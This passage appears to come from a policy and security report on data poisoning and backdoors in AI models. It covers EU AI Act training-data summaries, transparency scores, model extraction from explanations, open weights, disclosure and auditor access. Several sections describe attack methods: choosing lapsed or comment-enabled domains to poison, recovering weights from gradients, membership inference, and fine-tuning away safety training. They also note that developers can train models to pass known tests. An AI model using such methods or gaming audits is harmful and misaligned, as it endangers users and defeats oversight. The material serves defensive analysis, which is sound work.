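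The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It need not cover input the model receives during use, unless the model learns from it. Malicious instructions in a hospital note given to the model as input would therefore fall outside the summary.

### What an investigator could do with the summary

The summary is more useful once someone has found the poisoned pages. A researcher might recover a trigger from one model, perhaps with Microsoft's scanner, find the 250 pages by searching the web for it, and then want to know which other models were trained on them. How much the summary helps with this depends on how the pages reached the developer.

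| Route into the training data | What the public summary would show | The investigator's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot | Its name and a link, if available | Search the public copy for the pages |
| The developer's own crawler | The crawler's name, the months of collection and the top 10% of domains | Look for the crawler in the sites' server logs |
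| Dataset licensed from rightsholders | That such licences exist, and whether they cover text, images or other types | Ask the developer |
| Other private dataset | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Ask the developer or supplier |
| Text written by another AI model | The model's name and a link to its summary, if it is on the market | Repeat the search for that model |

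The first route gives the best lead because the investigator can examine the public dataset itself. The developer doesn't have to list the dataset's domains, but anyone can look them up. Finding the poisoned pages there would not prove that the model learned from them, since the developer may have filtered them out. The template requires the developer to describe only its general approach to selecting part of a dataset.

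For the second route, the crawler's name could matter more than the list of domains. Websites commonly log which crawlers fetched which pages and when, so a site's owner who still has those logs could use them to show that the developer's crawler copied the poisoned page on a particular day. The summary alone can't establish this, because a listed domain may have supplied thousands of harmless pages but not the poisoned one, and the poisoned page may have come from one of the 90% of domains that the developer left out.

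Data collection dates can rule models out. If the pages first appeared in March 2026 and a developer finished collecting all its data in January, its model could not have learned from them. This could save an investigator a lot of work, even though the template requires only the month.

The summary also has fields for naming models that the developer modified or used to generate training data. An investigator could use these fields to trace models descended from a poisoned one. Such names helped Blank and colleagues explain a model's sycophancy, but the template doesn't require the developer to say which model wrote each answer or to disclose the models' instructions.

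An investigator could also ask the developer about a specific domain. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions from parties with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders. But answering is voluntary, and the recommendation is about protected works, so a security researcher might not get an answer.

Finally, someone has to search the training data itself. If the data is private, only the developer can do that, and only if it kept the exact version used. Annex XI's passage on training data requires the developer to describe the data but not to keep it. For some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets the AI Office inspect the company's records and order it to retain data and documents. Such an order helps only if the developer hasn't already deleted the dataset.

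Documentation would narrow the search much more for a small dataset than for a large one. A datasheet for the hospital group's model could name the three wards that supplied its notes, while a description such as "web pages collected in 2025" could leave billions of pages to check. In a case like this, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would therefore help an investigator more than its rules for general-purpose models, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

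### Whether the list of domains helps an attacker

Attackers choosing sites to poison would learn very little from seeing the biggest ones, such as Wikipedia, in a published list of source domains, because they would guess those anyway.

The smaller domains are more informative. The template covers domains whose content the developer used in training, so at least some text from each listed site passed the filters. An attacker could search the list for sites that accept comments, run outdated software or have let their registration lapse. The list is a rougher guide than Dolma 3's published filters.

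The attacker would also have to wait for another crawl because the developer, unlike the users of Carlini and colleagues' image datasets, already has its copy of the content. A new owner of a lapsed domain could affect only later training, and only if the crawler returned and the filters accepted the new content.

Defenders can use the same list. Site owners who find their site on it have a reason to moderate old comment sections, and security researchers could watch the listed domains for changes of ownership. On balance, naming the domains probably helps attackers a little, but keeping them secret wouldn't stop an attacker who posts on many sites.

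The Commission limited what developers have to reveal to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which its notice mentions repeatedly. For example, the public summary doesn't have to include the exact mix of sources, because that could show competitors how the developer curates its data. The notice doesn't weigh the risk that someone might use the information to poison a model.

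Some of these limits also protect against attackers. Developers have to describe how they remove illegal content, but only in general terms, so an attacker can't use the summary to check whether a page would get past the developer's filters. Regulators get more detail about filtering, and Article 53 requires them to keep what they obtain confidential.

The document for companies that build on the model is a possible weak point because it includes curation methods, and an attacker could obtain it by posing as a company that intends to use the model. Developers may withhold trade secrets from it, and a general description of a filter is far less useful to an attacker than a working copy. Still, developers would be wise to leave out exact thresholds and lists of blocked words.

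To protect trade secrets, the template requires very little information about licensed and private datasets. If the poison came from one of them, an outside investigator would have almost no information to work with.

### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by university researchers, measures what AI companies disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on a 100-point scale. Some companies submitted reports on their practices, and the team gathered public information on six that did not. Companies could then respond and clarify.

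Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, three cover processing, and five cover properties such as its size, its languages and whether outsiders can access it. For each method of acquisition, one indicator calls for the five most important sources. A company could fully meet that standard without naming any small site, so even a perfect score would not reveal the 250 pages.

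IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. The top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, usage and the effects of their models on society.

The overall average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan and Klyman interpret the latest fall as a loss of transparency. Part of it could come from changes to the study, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI. But six companies that took part in both years also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Some companies also clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024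 but not in 2025, even though its score is one of the highest. The evidence that transparency fell is therefore fairly convincing, but the averages are not a convincing measure of how much.

Open weights did not guarantee openness about data or anything else. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release open models, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A hospital that chose a model from the second group could examine every weight and still learn little about how the developer had made it. The Allen Institute for AI, which was not among the 13 companies, has published its OLMo data, which would let an investigator search for the poisoned pages.

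Companies that had signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from subjects such as usage policies, so it is weak evidence that the code made training data more transparent. The team also finished scoring before October 2025, only weeks after the EU duties began and almost a year before enforcement, so a later edition will be a better test of the law.

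Documentation on model-sharing sites has also been patchy. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). According to Appel's summary, fewer than half of the models had a card. Authors filled in the sections on training and citation most often, but fewer than 20% of the cards had anything on risks, limitations and biases, or on environmental impact. A filled-in section can still be vague, so these figures probably overstate how much a reader would learn.

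Some documentation authors may not know what to write about security. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks mentioned, which included poisoning. A mandatory security section would at least make authors think about security.

Documentation rules would do less about dishonest authors. Liang and colleagues found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so someone who uploads a backdoored model has good reason to write a thorough card that leaves out only the poisoned examples.

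## What explanations, open weights and published weaknesses give an attacker

Documentation that honestly lists a model's weaknesses shows an attacker where to start. Explanations and open weights can help attackers too. In the simplest models, a single explanation reveals every weight, but there is much less evidence that explanations of language models leak anything comparable. For language models, open weights matter more than explanations, because attackers can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Openness helps someone who has planted a backdoor very little, since that person already knows the trigger.

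### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Suppose a hospital keeps its risk model private but explains each patient's score. A common explanation is the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that an outsider who receives gradients can copy a model with far fewer queries than one who receives only predictions.

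The linear case is the easiest to follow. The score is a weighted sum of d inputs, so the gradient is simply the list of weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

Suppose the weights for age, blood pressure and number of medicines are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.2. A 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and five medicines scores 2.1 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 4.5. That score gives the outsider one equation with three unknowns, so working out the weights would take the scores of three suitably different patients. A gradient explanation for any one patient lists all three weights. For a model that reads 784-pixel images, the outsider needs 784 predictions or one gradient.

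Many models turn the sum into a probability p with the logistic function, so the outsider has to divide the gradient by p(1 − p) to get the weights. At p = 0.8, a gradient entry of 0.032 means a weight of 0.032/0.16 = 0.2.

Milli and colleagues also analysed networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0), summed over the h units

Each hidden unit is either off and contributes nothing, or on and contributes a weighted sum of the inputs. While the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient doesn't change. When one unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's weights, apart from the sign. An outsider who locates these jumps can recover an equivalent network with a number of queries proportional to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units. With predictions alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion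 to d × h, where d is the number of inputs.

A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. A prediction supplies one number and a gradient supplies 784, so an outsider needs about 78,500 predictions to recover the weights but could in theory recover them from about 100 gradients. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

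For those they relied on experiments, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its predictions.

| Model copied | Images | Saving from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | About 1,000-fold, with a single gradient query |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 100-fold (10 queries instead of 1,000 for 95% accuracy) |
| The same network | Small photographs | At least 100-fold (100 queries instead of 10,000) |
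| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | Small photographs | 10-fold for 75% accuracy |

The saving shrank as the models grew, and gradients helped very little when the team tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18 network. Smoothing the gradients, which makes an explanation easier to read, gave almost no protection.

A stolen copy of a model is a security risk as well as a commercial one, because an attacker can search it for inputs that fool it, without query limits or monitoring, and then try those inputs on the original.

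### What explanations reveal about people

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, asked whether an explanation can reveal that a person's record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to one of those records affect the output less. The attacker therefore measures how much the entries of the explanation φ vary, and guesses that the record was in the training data if

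Σᵢ (φᵢ − average of φ)² ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. An explanation of (0.1, −0.1, 0) gives 0.02 and one of (2, −1, −1) gives 6, so the first record is the likelier member.

The attack did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, which have hundreds or thousands of features. It failed on two image datasets, on census records and on a dataset of diabetic patients. The Texas model was badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training data and 52% on new data. The census model scored 85% on both, so there was little information to leak. Explanations added nothing for an attacker who already knew the model's error on each record.

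Explanations that cite influential training records are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues studied explanations based on influence functions, which can also trace bad behaviour to its source in the training data. An attacker who requested enough explanations could recover almost the entire dataset when the data had many features. Unusual records influence a model more, so members of minorities were at higher risk. A hospital that uses influence functions to look for planted notes should therefore keep the results internal.

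Explanations can also expose someone who was never in the training data. Shapley values, a popular way to divide a score among its inputs, have a simple form in a linear model:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

xᵢ = average of xᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ

If the average age is 60, the model's weight for age is 0.03 and a patient's report shows that age contributed 0.3 points, the patient is 60 + 0.3/0.03 = 70 years old. Anyone who gets the report and knows the model can do this calculation.

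### What this means for current models

All of these experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Almost all concerned tables or images, and they describe text and language-model interfaces as "sparsely covered". Explanations still pose a real threat to older kinds of model. One team reconstructed people's private inputs from Shapley reports on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Another used gradients to copy an image classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million without them.

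How much explanations reveal about training data varies widely. In one study of loan data, attackers who saw what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision identified 5.13% of training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. In several other settings, attackers did barely better than chance. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many studies improve the attack and add explanations at the same time, so part of the reported gain would have occurred without the explanations.

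Turning explanations off gives limited protection, because an attacker can estimate them from predictions or steal a report meant for someone else. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations cut leaks about training records by 46.5% to 95%, while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But no defence in the review covers every route of attack. For example, training methods that protect the people in the dataset don't protect a new patient's report.

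Language models face other kinds of copying, which *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) divides into attacks that imitate a model's abilities, attacks that extract its training data and attacks that target its prompts. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that larger models may be more vulnerable to extraction. Chat services normally return text rather than gradients, so the results of Milli and colleagues don't apply to them directly. Those results are more relevant to special interfaces that a developer might build for auditors.

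### What open weights give each side

Much of the research on backdoors depends on open weights. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, Lasnier and colleagues could trace triggers through GAPERON because anyone can download it, and the AuditBench team planted its behaviours in an open Llama model. Outsiders can repeat this work without a company's permission.

Open weights let attackers compute gradients, which make the search for harmful inputs much more efficient. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. Hiding a model's weights therefore protects it only partly if a similar model is public. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, and the paper cites work in which fine-tuning on a small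 number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

Researchers have used interpretability findings to weaken models' safeguards. Detectors also do worse against attackers who know how they work.

Whether open weights help more than they harm depends on the attack. If someone has planted a backdoor in a model, publishing the weights gives defenders a chance to find it without helping the person who planted it. The main risk is that a third party recovers the trigger and uses it before anyone removes the backdoor. Open weights favour an attacker who wants to manipulate a sound model through its inputs, because they provide the gradients that attacker would otherwise lack. The developer also can't take the weights back after discovering such a problem.

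### Publishing a model's weak spots

Many developers release a new model with a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. Researchers also publish the limits of their defences. For example, Kramár and colleagues reported what share of each type of attack their probes for Gemini missed. These figures show a company considering such a probe where it needs a second safeguard, but they also show an attacker which type of attack to try first. The attacker could have learned this by trial and error, but at the risk of being noticed. A reasonable compromise is to publish the types of attack and the failure rates but keep working examples private.

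Software security has a more formal version of this compromise. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, from coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. In November 2025, for example, Google's Project Zero reported flaws affecting a Pixel phone. The Android team fixed them 71 days later, within the 90 days that Project Zero allows (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

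AI is now straining this system. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, reported seeing attackers probe a website about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion (Willison, 2026). He also found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, as Schneier (2026) reports in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. These cases involved public source code, which agents can read in full, but they suggest that a vague description in a system card conceals less than it used to, at least for a model with open weights.

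Hall and colleagues argue that AI needs a codified disclosure process too, with protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith. The terms of many AI services still forbid or discourage the testing that would find such flaws. Researchers may also not know whom to tell. If a model has memorised private records, the developer, the owner of the data and the people in the records all have interests, which may conflict. When an attack works on several companies' models, telling one developer isn't enough.

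The right procedure for handling a backdoor would depend on who runs the model. If a researcher found a trigger in a hosted model, the developer could block it in users' inputs within hours and then look for the poisoned data. The block would have to be broad, since altered versions of a trigger often work. With an open-weights model, the developer can't install the block on other people's machines. Someone has to tell every user what to filter out, which also reveals the trigger to attackers. They could warn the largest users privately first, but would probably have to publish the trigger soon afterwards.

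### A principle designed for systems with keys

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except the key is public. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps away people who would report flaws.

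*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the second part of this argument mathematically. In the model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which system to examine. Closed systems cost more to examine, and malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw. Suppose a researcher and a criminal are equally skilled, a flaw is worth 10 to the researcher and 100 to the criminal, and examining the closed system costs 20. The researcher examines the open system, because the closed one would cost more than its flaw is worth to them. If the criminal also examined the open system, they would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw first, for an expected gain of 50. Examining the closed system without competition earns the criminal 100 − 20 = 80, so they choose that system and find its flaw first.

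Park and Park prove that when there are many hackers and systems, malicious hackers' share of the value found is larger than their share of the hacker population in closed systems, and smaller in open ones. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, which is generous for a language model with 70 billion parameters. Their model also stops when someone finds the flaw, because it assumes that well-meaning finders will get it fixed.

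Kerckhoffs's principle applies poorly to language models because they have no short key that the owner can replace after a leak. A model's behaviour is spread across its weights, and replacing those requires further training. Hall and colleagues add that outsiders can't fully analyse a model without its training data, which may be private, and that publishing the measures a developer optimises can make them easier to game. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security, since biological weaknesses are hard to fix too.

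Some of the defences around a model satisfy the principle. Anyone may know how digital signatures work, because only the signing key has to stay secret. Similarly, the method of reading Wikipedia's articles in random order can be public because the order changes each time. However, these defences protect files and data collection, not the model's behaviour.

Attackers can follow the principle too. The cryptographic backdoor that Christiano and colleagues analysed stays hidden as long as the attacker's key stays secret, so keeping defences secret would not help against it. With ordinary backdoors, the attacker has already won the race that Park and Park describe, having known about the flaw from the start. More scrutiny can only help the defender catch up, so the case for openness is stronger for these backdoors than for accidental flaws.

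### Deep access for auditors, less for the public

Developers can get more scrutiny without publishing everything by giving auditors access that the public doesn't have. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send prompts to a model will miss too much. For example, a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities and examine its activations. They can investigate poisoning directly if they have the training data.

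Casper and colleagues also claim that internal access can provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Their example is a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. This is sound in principle but would rarely settle the matter in practice, because the classifier might be too simple to find the information, and a capable model probably does encode a user's politics, whether or not this affects its answers.

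Later evidence partly supports their case. In AuditBench, tools that read the model's internals helped much less than automated prompting did, so access to activations isn't automatically an advantage. The best argument for deeper access when looking for backdoors is that it allows methods that prompting can't replace, such as comparing a model's weights with those of a clean original or searching its training data.

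*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because it poses fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model and shows how the system behaves. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Checking for a hidden trigger seems a clear case where auditors need more.

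Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak the model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- **Technical.** Auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never hands over the weights. They could first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data.
- **Physical.** Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
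- **Legal.** Contracts and laws bind auditors to confidentiality and independence, as in financial auditing.

The technical safeguard is the hardest to design because, as Milli and colleagues found, explanations can reveal the model itself. If an interface returned an activation of 2 and its product with a weight, 0.6, an auditor could divide 0.6 by 2 to get the weight, 0.3. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Gradients raise a similar concern. In a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per token, the gradients for about two million tokens would contain as many numbers as there are weights. That is a good reason to log and limit such queries, although it doesn't mean that anyone could solve for the weights.

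A secure room avoids most of this, although the developer still decides what happens inside it. In the 2026 investigation at OpenAI's offices, for example, the investigators could not query the main model. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more, partly because a thorough audit might expose poor practices. They also warn that a shallow audit can give the public false confidence.

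They therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had. For a hospital choosing a model, that statement could matter as much as the verdict, because "no backdoor found" is weak evidence if the auditors could only send prompts and didn't know the trigger.
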